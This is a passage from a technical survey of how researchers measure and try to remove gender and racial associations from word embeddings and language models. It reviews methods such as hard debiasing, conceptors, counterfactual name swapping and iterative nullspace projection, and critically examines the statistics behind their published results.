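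Replacing the names and also training the model to tell gendered words from neutral ones worked better, lowering accuracy to 51.6%. The extra training alone gave 57.4%, so replacing the names seems to have helped, at least for these occupations and this small corpus. However, the replaced names no longer have their own vectors, which is a problem for anyone who needs to represent people by name.

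## Racial associations of names before and after debiasing

Most debiasing methods target gender. The few that target race have lowered WEAT scores for names considerably. But the articles that introduced them do not report whether a program could still sort the debiased names by race, although Gonen and Goldberg had used that kind of test to recover gender.

### Why race is harder than gender

English has no racial equivalent of *she* and *he*, so researchers usually estimate a race direction from names. However, names such as *Emily* and *Lakisha* differ in how common they are and when they were popular, as well as in the race of their typical bearers, so a direction calculated from them reflects all of these differences.

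There are also more than two racial groups. The average vectors for two groups of names differ along one direction, but those for four groups can differ along three independent directions. Removing the direction that separates Black and White names therefore does not necessarily bring Hispanic names closer to either group.

Many of the names are rare. Dev and Phillips had trouble with Hispanic names, which appear less often in Wikipedia than European American names and so have less reliable vectors. They used word counts to pick the more frequent ones. Rarity also distorts WEAT, which tends to give higher anti-Black scores where Black names are scarce.

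Finally, a single name can be associated with race, gender and religion at once. Dev and Phillips's African American list contains Darnell, Hakim, Jermaine, Kareem, Jamal, Leroy, Tyrone, Rasheed, Yvette, Malika, Latonya and Jasmine. Hakim, Kareem and Rasheed are Arabic names that many Muslims of other races have, so a direction calculated from this list may partly reflect religion. *What's in a Name?* (2019) describes a similar overlap in full names from a collection of biographies. K-means sorted the name vectors into twelve clusters, including one of mostly White men, one of mostly White women and one of mostly Asian names.

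### A search that does not start from lists

WEAT can only find associations that a researcher has thought to test. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Nathaniel Swinger and colleagues used a program to assemble the lists. The program starts with first names given to at least 1,000 people in US Social Security records for 1938 to 2017. A classifier then discards the fifth of them whose vectors mostly reflect other meanings, such as May and Virginia. K-means divides the remaining 6,300 or so names into twelve clusters, using only their vectors.

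Next, the program sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, again by k-means. The categories correspond to subjects such as food, sport, occupations and crime.

Within each category, the program assigns every word to the name cluster whose average vector is closest. It then picks three words for each cluster. If $\bar X_i$ is the average of the names in cluster *i*, *μ* is the average of all twelve cluster averages, and $\bar A_j$ is the average of the words in category *j*, the program picks the words with the highest values of

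$$(\bar X_i-\mu)\cdot(w-\bar A_j)$$

The words the program picks for a cluster of names differ from the rest of their category in much the same direction as the cluster differs from other names. Among food words in the Google News embedding, it picked *tortillas*, *salsa* and *tequila* for a cluster that was 70% Hispanic, and *kosher*, *hummus* and *bagel* for a cluster of Israeli names.

Picking the best three words from hundreds would produce high scores even if names and words were unrelated. The program therefore applies 10,000 random rotations to the name vectors, which preserve the angles between names but randomize the angles between names and words. After each rotation, it picks the best words again and records their score. The p-value is the proportion of rotations that score at least as high as the original vectors. A correction for multiple tests then limits the expected share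 of false discoveries to 5%.

Twelve clusters of names and 64 categories of words give 768 possible links. The program found 235 significant links in word2vec, 160 in fastText and 442 in GloVe. A significant link shows only that a group of names and a group of words are related, and most people would consider the one between Israeli names and bagels harmless.

Swinger and colleagues therefore asked US crowd workers which group of names, out of about eight on average, society would associate with each set of three words. For word2vec, the workers' most common answer matched the program's choice for 72% of the links in the twelve strongest categories, and they rated 35% of the links as offensive. Many people did not recognize the names well enough to judge, and only 37% of applicants passed a qualifying test that required matching more than half of 36 sample names to the right group.

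### The effect of gender debiasing

Swinger and colleagues also ran the program on the hard-debiased Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues released. According to birth records, the share of women in a cluster ranged from 4% to 98% in the original embedding and from 5% to 99% in the debiased one.

That range suggests that debiasing changed nothing, but it depends on only two clusters. Before debiasing, six of the twelve clusters were either at least 85% female or at most 5% female. Afterwards, only two were. The clusters with the largest shares of Black names also changed:

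| Embedding | Typical names | Female | Black | Crime words linked to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Marquisha, Latisha, Takiyah | 89% | 48% | *grand jury indicted*, *degree murder*, *violating probation* |
| Original | Dashaun, Jamell, Demetrius | 5% | 32% | *aggravated robbery*, *aggravated assault*, *felonious assault* |
| Hard-debiased | Shaneka, Dondre, Tavon | 49% | 49% | *aggravated robbery*, *aggravated assault*, *felonious assault* |

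Before debiasing, k-means put most of these names into separate clusters for women and men. Afterwards, it grouped women's and men's names together, and the program linked the new cluster to the same three crime words as the earlier men's cluster. Race seems to have had more influence on the grouping once the vectors contained less information about gender. These results come from only one run of k-means on each embedding, and another run might divide the names differently.

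*Aggravated robbery* is closer to this cluster than to any of the other eleven, but the score compares crime words with one another, so it does not show whether the names are closer to crime in general. A cluster that was 89% White also had crime words, but for different kinds of crime: *child endangerment*, *unlawful possession* and *vehicular homicide*. In the original embedding, the links to robbery and assault words were among those that crowd workers considered both stereotypical and most offensive.

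Hard debiasing did weaken the links for strongly gendered names. The most male cluster after debiasing, with names such as Brian, Matthew and Wayne, had no significant links. The most male cluster in the original embedding, with names such as Keith, Alfred and Stan, had five in the twelve strongest categories. The most female cluster had two after debiasing, while the two most female clusters in the original had five and nine. The clusters contain different names in each run, so these comparisons are approximate. They fit the method's design, which removes a gender direction and leaves any racial difference at right angles to it unchanged.

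### Whether deleting the names would be enough

Swinger and colleagues tested whether deleting all names from the data would still leave the associations in the remaining words. In the original embedding, the program had linked *hostess* and *volleyball* to one cluster of women's names, and *cab driver* and *cornerback* to the cluster of men's names that was 32% Black. If *hostess* differs from *cab driver* in roughly the same direction as *volleyball* differs from *cornerback*, then the sport on someone's profile could affect which job seems to suit them, even if the profile has no name.

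For two name clusters, *i* and *i′*, and two word categories, *j* and *j′*, the test checks whether

$$(\bar A_{ij}-\bar A_{i'j})\cdot(\bar A_{ij'}-\bar A_{i'j'})>0$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average of the three words that the program picked for cluster *i* in category *j*. This was true of 99% of the 2,713 combinations of significant links in word2vec, 98% of 1,125 in fastText and 97% of 1,796 in GloVe.

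The baseline should be higher than 50%, the rate at which two unrelated differences would pass. The program picked all of these words because they lie along the line between the same two name clusters, so the two differences are already related. If each had a cosine of 0.35 with that line and they were otherwise unrelated, their inner product in 300 dimensions would be positive about 99% of the time.

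A better baseline would be to repeat the whole procedure with randomly rotated names, keep only words that score as highly as the real ones, and count how many combinations pass. The program already generates the rotations, but the article does not include this count. If rotated names also gave a result near 99%, the original number would mostly reflect how the program selects words.

The practical conclusion doesn't depend on this statistic, because deleting the rows for *Latisha* and *Brian* from a table of vectors doesn't change the other rows. *Hostess* remains exactly as close to *volleyball*. The missing baseline would help show how much of that closeness is related to gender or race.

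### Removing a direction calculated from names

The association between race and pleasantness does not depend on one set of attribute words. Sutton and colleagues tested the European American and African American names from the original WEAT study against a much larger vocabulary of emotion words, and again found that the European American names were closer to the positive words.

To remove the association, Dev and Phillips projected out the difference between two groups' average name vectors, as they had for gender. The words nearest the Hispanic direction included *latino* and *hispanic*, which suggests that the direction captured ethnicity, but they also included *drugs* and *illegal*. Slang terms for African Americans were near the African American direction.

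Each group had twelve names. Dev and Phillips used half of them to calculate the direction and the other half for a WEAT with positive and negative words, then averaged the results of three splits. This is a better experiment than most in this literature because it tests on different names, and a method can easily equalize the names it was given. Compared with European American names, the effect size fell from 1.803 to 0.425 for African American names and from 1.461 to 0.480 for Hispanic names.

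These reductions are much larger than the same method achieved for gender on career and family words, where *d* fell by only a quarter. But each group has only six names. If the standard deviation is taken across the names, as in the original formula, randomly splitting twelve names into two equal groups typically gives a *d* of about 0.6, positive or negative. The scores after debiasing could therefore be noise around zero, or there could be a moderate association that the test is too small to detect. Dev and Phillips give no p-values.

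Some of the reduction may also come from word frequency. If the African American names are rarer, the direction between the two groups' average vectors partly reflects the difference between common and rare words. Removing that direction would then lower the score for other rare names, whether or not the racial associations changed. Matching the names for frequency would separate the two effects.

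The method reduced age associations less, lowering *d* only from 0.915 to 0.704. The word lists may be the reason, because the older names include Amy and the younger ones include Arthur.

*A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) proposed another way to find a direction when words have no natural opposites. The method pairs every word on one list with every word on the other, subtracts the vectors in each pair, and finds the main direction that the differences share. Two lists of twelve names give 144 differences, but these differences contain no more information than the original 24 vectors.

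When this approach is applied to race, the main direction it finds could be gender. The differences include variation within each list as well as between the lists, so this could happen if both lists mix women's and men's names and gender separates the names more strongly than race does. Simple averaging largely avoids this risk.

### Shrinking several directions at once

Projection removes one direction completely and leaves the others alone. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, instead shrink many directions by different amounts. They put the vectors of *k* names, Black and White together, into a matrix *Z* and calculate

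$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},\qquad R=\tfrac{1}{k}ZZ^{\top}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and *α* controls the strength of the debiasing. The matrix *C*, called a conceptor, picks out the directions in which the names have their largest components. Multiplying every word's vector by *I* − *C* shrinks those directions. A direction in which the names have a mean squared component of *σ* keeps this fraction of its length:

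$$\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\sigma+\alpha^{-2}}$$

If *α* is 2, a direction with a *σ* of 0.25 keeps half its length, while one with a *σ* of 0.01 keeps 96%.

The calculation doesn't use the racial label of any name. It shrinks whatever is prominent in the names as a whole, including features that all names share, and it affects race only to the extent that race is prominent too. Karve and colleagues write that this "hopefully identifies the most important bias directions". They tested it on European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words:

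| Embedding | *d* before | *d* after | *p* before | *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| word2vec | −0.27 | −0.55 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| ELMo | 1.37 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

In GloVe, the method halved the effect size, but the association remained statistically significant. In fastText, a weak association reversed direction and became weaker. Karve and colleagues conclude that the method mitigated racial bias in every embedding except GloVe.

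The word2vec result does not support that conclusion, because the vectors had no significant association before debiasing and the score moved further from zero afterward. The starting value is surprising because Caliskan and colleagues had found a large association in word2vec vectors that were also trained on Google News. One possible explanation is that Karve and colleagues looked up the names in lower case, since the embedding has separate vectors for *Jamal* and *jamal*.

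Some of the p-values also conflict with the effect sizes. In a one-sided test, a negative *d* should have a p-value above about 0.5, and a positive *d* should have one below about 0.5. Three of the ten results in the table break this rule, including the debiased results for both ELMo and BERT.

The ELMo and BERT results have another problem. These 2018 language models compute a new vector each time a word appears, so Karve and colleagues took the names' vectors from occurrences in the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American text published in 1961. Names such as Latisha and Lakisha are unlikely to appear in it. The GloVe result is therefore the most reliable of the five, and it shows a partial reduction in racial associations.

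Conceptors can be combined, which suits names in particular. A researcher can calculate one conceptor for race and another for gender, then combine them into a third that shrinks the directions prominent in either. This addresses the overlap between racial and gender signals without requiring lists that isolate one of them. Karve and colleagues report results for such combinations only with gender lists.

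### Debiasing more than two groups

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard and soft debiasing to any number of groups. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences that US users posted on Reddit. Their method starts from sets of words that name the groups, such as *black*, *caucasian* and *asian*, and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the members of each set differ. With three groups, the method can keep two or more directions instead of one. The rest of the procedure is the same as for gender.

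Manzini and colleagues introduced the mean average cosine distance (MAC) to measure the result. MAC is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the group words and lists of stereotyped words, so a score of 1 means that the average similarity is zero. For race, MAC rose from 0.892 to 0.925 with hard debiasing and to 0.985 with soft debiasing.

However, MAC does not compare the groups with one another. Suppose *black* has a cosine of 0.15 with *criminal* and *caucasian* has a cosine of 0.05. A method that lowers these to 0.10 and 0.00 improves MAC from 0.90 to 0.95, but the gap between the groups is still 0.10. A method that gives both words a cosine of 0.10 closes the gap but leaves MAC at 0.90. The published scores show that the group words moved away from the stereotypes on average, but not whether the gaps between groups narrowed. They also concern words for races, so they provide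 no direct evidence about names.

Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, debiased race, gender and religion together, using Black and White names for race. Their HardWEAT method gives the names on its lists new vectors, spaced evenly around circles so that neither group is closer to any set of attribute words. Their SoftWEAT method moves each list of names and its nearest neighbours towards a direction at right angles to the attribute words the names had been close to.

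Popović and colleagues report an average effect size for race in word2vec of 0.56 before debiasing, 0.38 after conceptor debiasing, 0.16 after SoftWEAT at full strength and exactly 0 after HardWEAT. HardWEAT reaches 0 because it moves the same names that the test uses. It treats a Black name missing from the lists as a neutral word, so that name's vector barely changes.

HardWEAT also separates the listed names from many of the words they had been related to. In GloVe, it lowered the correlation with human ratings on one word similarity benchmark from 76.0 to 63.4 on a scale of 100. SoftWEAT at full strength lowered it only to 71.4. SoftWEAT shifts all the names on a list together, so their positions relative to one another stay the same, and any division between women's and men's names within the list remains.

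Cafferata and Beiró observe in *Name-Based Embedding Debiasing* that debiasing methods for static embeddings often fail to improve several bias metrics at once. This is a particular concern for racial bias, because nearly all the evidence that these methods reduce it comes from WEAT and MAC.

### The missing recovery tests

To run a recovery test for race, researchers would remove a race direction and then train a classifier to distinguish Black names from White ones. None of the articles on the methods above reports this experiment or a test of whether names still cluster by race after debiasing.

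The closest evidence is in an appendix by Manzini and colleagues, who adapted the neighbour test from *Lipstick on a Pig* but reported results only for religion. The test correlates an occupation's original lean towards a group with the number of its nearest neighbours that leaned towards the same group. For *muslim*, the correlation was 0.858 before debiasing and 0.774 after they removed one direction. Removing two or three directions lowered it only to 0.715 and 0.712, respectively. For *jew*, it rose from 0.767 to 0.795 with one direction removed and fell to 0.736 with three.

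Manzini and colleagues concluded that removing the bias component was not enough to eliminate the clusters. The same may well be true of race, but results for religious words and occupations are weak evidence about first names.

Lauscher and colleagues ran clustering and classifier tests after debiasing, but they used words for flowers and insects and words for science and art, not names. Swinger and colleagues found clusters of names that clearly reflected race after hard debiasing, but nobody had tried to remove race from those vectors.

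Racial clusters would likely survive debiasing by projection, since it removes one direction out of 300 and Black and White names probably differ in many. However, *The SAME score* (2022) points out that recovered groups may reflect relations other than the bias under study. In the Google News embedding, for instance, the program linked the men's cluster that was 32% Black to *cornerback*, *tailback* and *wide receiver*. A classifier could identify many of those names from sports coverage alone, and its success would not show that the text was hostile to people with those names.

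Some groups would be hard to test with first names. Swinger and colleagues found no cluster of typically Asian American first names, even when they increased the number of clusters, perhaps because many Asian Americans have first names that are common among other Americans. When they used surnames instead, they found a largely Asian cluster, with names such as Yu, Feng and Nakamura.

The experiment would be simple for Black and White names. Researchers have racial statistics for thousands of first names, so they could label names without using the vectors, calculate the race direction from some and test the classifier on others. They would have to match the two groups for frequency, because otherwise the classifier could separate them by how rare the names are.

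## Swapping names and gendered words in the training text

An embedding learns its associations from text, so an engineer can also try to balance the text before training. If *kitchen* appears near *man* as often as near *woman*, training is less likely to place it closer to one of them. An engineer can swap words in the text without finding a gender direction, but someone must decide which words to swap, and the first versions of this method left out names.

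### Adding copies or swapping in place

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which keeps the original text and adds a copy with the gendered words swapped. If *D* is a set of examples *x* with correct answers *y*, and *c* is the rule for swapping words, the new training set is

$$D\cup\{(c(x),y)\}_{(x,y)\in D}$$

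The answer *y* stays the same when the words are swapped because it should not depend on gender. Word embeddings are trained without such answers, so the engineer only has to add the altered copy to the corpus. If *kitchen* appears near *woman* 80 times and near *man* 20 times in the original text, the copy reverses those counts, and the combined text has 100 of each.

The simplest rule uses a list of word pairs, such as *actor* and *actress*, and swaps each listed word for its partner. A more careful rule uses grammar to decide whether *her* should become *him* or *his*. It also leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to someone mentioned by name, so that Queen Elizabeth does not become King Elizabeth.

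Lu and colleagues tested the careful rule on a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The rule reduced the average gap between the program's scores for *he* and *she* across occupations by 66%. Hard debiasing reduced it by 32%, and the two together reduced it by 83%. Accuracy barely changed.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, proposed swapping words in place instead. Their method, counterfactual data substitution, gives each document a one-half chance of having its gendered words swapped. It swaps them throughout the document so that *he* does not turn into *she* halfway through a story. In the example, *kitchen* would then appear near each word about 50 times.

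They preferred substitution because duplicated text has unusual word statistics: almost every word occurs an even number of times, and almost none occurs exactly once. They assumed that this might harm the vectors. Substitution did better than augmentation in 80% of their WEAT comparisons, excluding one test on which the methods were indistinguishable, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

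### What happens when names stay the same

Swapping only words such as *he* and *she* does not change the link between *Amy* and *wedding*. If *wedding* appears near *Amy* 30 times and near *John* 10 times, adding a swapped copy of the text doubles both counts and leaves the ratio at three to one.

Dev and Phillips ran this experiment on Wikipedia. They swapped the words in 75 gendered pairs with a probability of 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and trained new GloVe vectors on each version. They did not change the names, and they measured the result with WEAT and their embedding coherence test.

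The coherence test is the earlier comparison of two occupation rankings, one by closeness to the average female word and one by closeness to the average male word. Its score is Spearman's correlation between them:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Here *k* is the number of occupations and *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between an occupation's two ranks. Suppose the order is *nurse*, *teacher*, *doctor*, *soldier* for the female average and *doctor*, *teacher*, *nurse*, *soldier* for the male one. The ranks of *nurse* and *doctor* each differ by two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the score is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The score depends only on order, so an embedding could score 1 even if every occupation were closer to the male average.

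The version with gendered words and the version with names gave very different results:

| Probability of flipping | Coherence, gendered words | Coherence, names | WEAT, career and family (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0.832 | 1.623 |
| 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.714 | 1.164 |
| 0.75 | 0.984 | 0.662 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.587 | 1.03 |

At a flipping probability of 0.5, the occupations had almost the same order for female and male words, but the orders for women's and men's names had moved further apart. Dev and Phillips attribute the lack of improvement to the names being left unchanged, but that does not explain why their orders moved further apart. Flipping words one at a time can leave *Mary* beside *he* and *her* in the same sentence, and the vectors did become worse in general. Their score on the WordSim-353 benchmark dropped from 0.637 to 0.567, whereas projection lowered it only to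 0.627.

WEAT scores moved in the opposite direction, toward less bias. Like the projection scores, they are probably based on names, because flipping every *he* and *she* should have reversed the sign of a test based on those words. If so, flipping made the names look less biased on WEAT and more biased on projection.

Exempting words that refer to named people causes a related problem. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text about Tom that says "He is a successful and powerful executive". The rule leaves *he* unchanged when copying the sentence, so *he* now appears near *executive* twice, which they argue could strengthen the stereotype. However, the amount of text also doubles, so the imbalance in such sentences stays proportionally the same. That is still a serious shortcoming for news articles and encyclopedias, which are largely about named people.

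### Matching 2,500 pairs of names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore gave each name a fixed partner of the other gender. Their names intervention uses US Social Security records of births since 1880, which count how many girls and boys received each name. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender and plotted each one as a point, with the count for its usual gender on one axis and the count for the other gender on the second. An algorithm then found the one-to-one matching *π* with the smallest total distance between partners:

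$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{2500}\bigl\|p_i-q_{\pi(i)}\bigr\|$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the point for a woman's name and *q<sub>π(i)</sub>* is the point for its partner. Names close together on this plot are similar both in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender.

Matching by frequency alone could pair *Taylor*, a name used by both women and men, with *John*. The swap would then rename a man called Taylor *John* but change his pronouns to *she* and *her*.

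Matching names only by how strongly they indicate gender could pair *James* with the much rarer *Sybil*. Suppose *James* appears 1,000 times and *Sybil* 10 times, and the program swaps half of each. *Sybil* keeps 5 of its own contexts and gains 500 from *James*, while *James* keeps 500 and gains 5. Both names now appear almost entirely in contexts that originally contained *James*, so *Sybil* also links typically male subjects to one another. If the two names were equally common, each would get half its contexts from the female name and half from the male name.

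However, the names are matched by their frequency among births, which can be quite different from their frequency in a corpus. Wikipedia has fewer biographies of women than of men, so a man's name may appear there far more often than a woman's name given to as many babies. The problem with *James* and *Sybil* could then recur in a milder form.

Many names, such as *Rose* and *Mark*, are also ordinary words, so the method uses software that recognizes names in context to avoid swapping the ordinary words by mistake. Swapping names also lets the pronouns change with them, so the method doesn't have to exempt sentences about named people such as Tom.

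### Comparison with hard debiasing

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large collection of news articles. They compared the swapping methods with a version of hard debiasing that removes two directions instead of one, and with another that also equalizes the 2,500 pairs of names. These are the WEAT effect sizes:

| Method | Gigaword, mathematics and arts | Gigaword, career and family | Wikipedia, mathematics and arts | Wikipedia, career and family |
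|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.88 |
| Augmentation, all gendered words | 0.67 | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| Augmentation, named people exempt | 1.16 | 1.77 | 1.52 | 1.84 |
| Substitution with names | −0.19 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| Hard debiasing, two directions | −0.73 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.67 |
| Hard debiasing, names equalized | 0.30 | 0.59 | −0.46 | 0.85 |

Only the career and family test uses first names; the mathematics test uses words such as *he* and *daughter*. Augmentation that didn't swap names barely changed the career and family scores, which is clearer evidence than the flipping experiment that names need to be handled separately. Swapping the names reduced the association, but it was still large and statistically significant in both corpora. Ordinary hard debiasing reduced it more on Gigaword and about as much on Wikipedia.

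Equalizing the names produced the lowest career and family scores, partly because it is designed to make the two names in each pair equally close to every neutral word. Hall Maudslay and colleagues write that they could detect no bias on Wikipedia after this step, but their p-value for career and family was a borderline 0.05.

*d* stayed surprisingly high after the names exchanged contexts. Unequal frequencies in the text may be one reason. Another possible reason is that *d* can stay high even when the gap between the names becomes small. This could also explain why augmentation hardly changed the mathematics score on Wikipedia, although it should have made *he* and *she* about equally common near *algebra*. The article does not report the gaps, so readers cannot tell from these scores how far the associations weakened.

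Gonen and Goldberg had used a clustering test to criticize hard debiasing, and the names intervention did better on that test. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reduced the word vectors to two dimensions before clustering and scored the result with the V-measure, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to gender and 1 if they match it perfectly. Substitution with names lowered the score by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Hard debiasing with equalized names lowered it by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia.

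The V-measure drops quickly when a few words move to the wrong cluster, so this reduction is smaller than it sounds. If the mistakes are evenly divided between the genders, a score of 0.420 means the clusters still sort about 86% of the words correctly, and 0.609 means about 92%. On Wikipedia, a classifier trained on 1,000 words recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the other words. This was the best result of any method in the comparison, but most of the gender information remained.

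Some of that gender information should remain after a swap. *Amy* still appears near *she*, and *mother* near *daughter*, because the pronouns and nouns change together. The test's description doesn't mention excluding names or words like *mother*, so the program may be sorting words that are supposed to keep their gender. The rest of the information probably comes from links between words that are not on the swap list. Swapping *he* and *she* doesn't change how often *nurse* appears near *caregiver*, so the two can remain neighbours even if women's and men's names are equally common around both.

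The method's clearest advantage is that it keeps useful information about gender. On 506 analogies such as *boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*, the swapping methods made fewer errors than ordinary vectors. The best version of hard debiasing had an error rate of 27.1% on Gigaword, compared with 9.3% for ordinary vectors, and 18.8% on Wikipedia, compared with 8.7%. Scores for word similarity changed very little under any method.

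### What a swapped name still carries

The matching ignores age, class and race. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) shows examples generated with the published list of names, in which *Ryan* becomes *Shirley* and *Lorna* becomes *Tomas*. Most American Shirleys are much older than most Ryans, so the first swap changes the person's likely age as well as gender. The second may suggest a different ethnic background. Some of these differences may average out over thousands of pairs, but the method doesn't ensure it.

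Word lists also produce mistakes. In the same examples, swapping changes a woman's bachelor's degree into a man's "Spinster of Science", and *Shirley* enjoys challenging *himself* because the list lacks *himself* and *herself*. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that some words, such as *breastfeed*, have no counterpart for the other gender, and that pairing *manager* with *manageress* could reinforce the idea that managers are men.

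Swapping also requires the original corpus and retraining, so someone who has only the finished vectors cannot use it. They can still apply a projection, which takes seconds.

### Extensions to race

Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested swapping names to reduce racial bias but expected pairs to be hard to find. There are more than two racial groups, and there is no agreed list matching Black names to White names such as *Emily*. Pairing rare Black names with common White ones would also create the same mismatch in frequency as pairing *Sybil* with *James*.

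*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) describes a way to swap names without fixed pairs. The method uses lists of first names and surnames for four US groups and replaces a name with a random one from another group. Each first name comes from data in which everyone with that name belonged to the same group. In one example, "Vazquez and Maritza" becomes "Banks and Maritza", where "Maritza" still indicates ethnicity.

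An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether balancing names helps a language model that has already been trained on other text. They further trained BERT on multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded, for each name, how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. For example, it chose wrong answers containing *violent* 183 times out of 5,457 when the question was about Nichelle. For most pairs of groups, these error rates could be used to tell almost perfectly which group a name belonged to.

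An and Rudinger next replaced the names in the training questions so that names from four racial or ethnic groups and both genders appeared equally often, which made the training set 16 times larger. They found this "rather ineffective" and concluded that most of the bias came from BERT's original training. BERT also splits less common names into several pieces, which balancing the questions doesn't change, and the number of pieces affected its answers even among names of the same race and gender.

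Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, changed the training text itself. They collected 98,583 passages in which people had rewritten references to gender, race or age, and used them to train a program that makes such changes automatically. The program can replace names and adjust related words in the passage. They trained a language model, FairBERTa, on text the program had altered, and found that it was typically fairer than comparable models and performed about as well on other tasks.

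One of their measures counts how often a model's answer changes when the same program alters the question. A model trained on the program's rewrites has an advantage on that measure, so a good score is weaker evidence than one from an independent test.

### Swapping text for language models

Swapping names as well as gendered words can also reduce bias when engineers alter the training text for a specific task. Tokpo and Calders trained BERT to predict occupations from biographies selected to exaggerate gender bias. The gap between women and men in how often the model correctly identified their occupation was 0.105 with the original text, 0.065 after swapping gendered words and 0.045 after swapping names as well.

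Which text is swapped seems to matter more than the method. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) found that augmenting the general training text of BERT and a similar model, ALBERT, did not significantly reduce this kind of gap by itself. Swapping names and gendered words in the biographies did, and doing both worked best.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) further trained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on text with swapped gender words. These models often scored better than the originals on bias tests, but so did models further trained on unswapped text. On one test of biased language, the largest model did better after training on unswapped text than on text with the simplest form of swapping. Without the comparison to unswapped text, a researcher could easily credit the swaps with an improvement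 that came from the extra training.

Görge and colleagues also had a person check 100 sentences for each type of swap. The simple word-list method made the right decision for 40% of the sentences about gender, 23% of those about age and 6% of those about religion. When a language model helped choose the words and checked the results, the figures rose to 77%, 78% and 46%. But this version altered so few sentences about age and religion that the imbalance between groups shrank by only 6% to 7%.

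## Erasing everything a linear classifier can use

After engineers swapped names and gendered words in Wikipedia, a classifier could still recover the gender associations of most words from the new vectors. Another family of methods, called concept erasure, alters the vectors until a certain kind of classifier cannot predict gender from them, instead of choosing a gender direction from pairs such as *she* and *he*. The firmest results are for linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

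### Train a classifier, remove its direction, repeat

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Its co-authors included Gonen and Goldberg, who had earlier used a classifier to recover gender from hard-debiased vectors. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors, then projects the direction of the classifier's weight vector, *w*, out of every word vector. This removes one dimension and makes every word vector's inner product with *w* zero, so the classifier gives the same answer for every word. INLP repeats the process on the altered vectors until a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing.

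In the toy example, Amy started at (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) and John at (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707). Removing the pronoun direction left their second numbers different, so the names could still be distinguished. A classifier trained on the names would find the direction (0.707, 0.707, 0), and removing it turns both vectors into (0, 0, 0.707). With thousands of words, the differences do not all lie along one line, so the program repeats the step.

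Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on a GloVe embedding. Like Gonen and Goldberg, they labelled words by their original projection on the difference between *he* and *she*. They used the 7,500 most male words, the 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral ones. Before debiasing, a linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy fell to 49.3%. The V-measure between K-means clusters and the gender labels fell from 1, a perfect match, to 0.003. In WEAT with men's and women's names, the associations with career and family, with mathematics, and with science were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761).

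A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. In Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test for occupations, the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

INLP works better than hard debiasing partly because it removes more directions, but also because it learns which directions to remove. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions taken from the gendered word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, a linear classifier still predicted gender with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions learned by INLP reduced this to 54.4%. Much of the gender information evidently lies in directions that people would be unlikely to define with a pair of words.

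The method greatly changed the nearest neighbours of first names. *Emma*'s went from *Emily*, *Lucy* and *Sarah* to *Grint*, *Frain* and *Watson*. *Robert* moved from *Richard* to *Pattinson*, and *Sophia* from *Anna* to *Hagia*. The names no longer sit among other names of the same gender, but *Emma* is still close to *Watson*, the surname of a well-known actress, so a reader could guess the gender.

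Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to a program that predicts people's occupations from short online biographies. They measured the gap between women and men in how often the program identified an occupation correctly, combined over 28 occupations:

| Input to the program | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
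| Sum of fastText word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT vectors | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The gap in each occupation also became less correlated with the share of women in it. With fastText vectors, the correlation fell from 0.896 to 0.425. In an earlier experiment that deleted all names and pronouns from the biographies, it was still 0.71. Removing directions from the vectors therefore left a lower correlation than deleting those words from the text, probably because other words in a biography also indicate gender.

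### One projection in place of thirty-five

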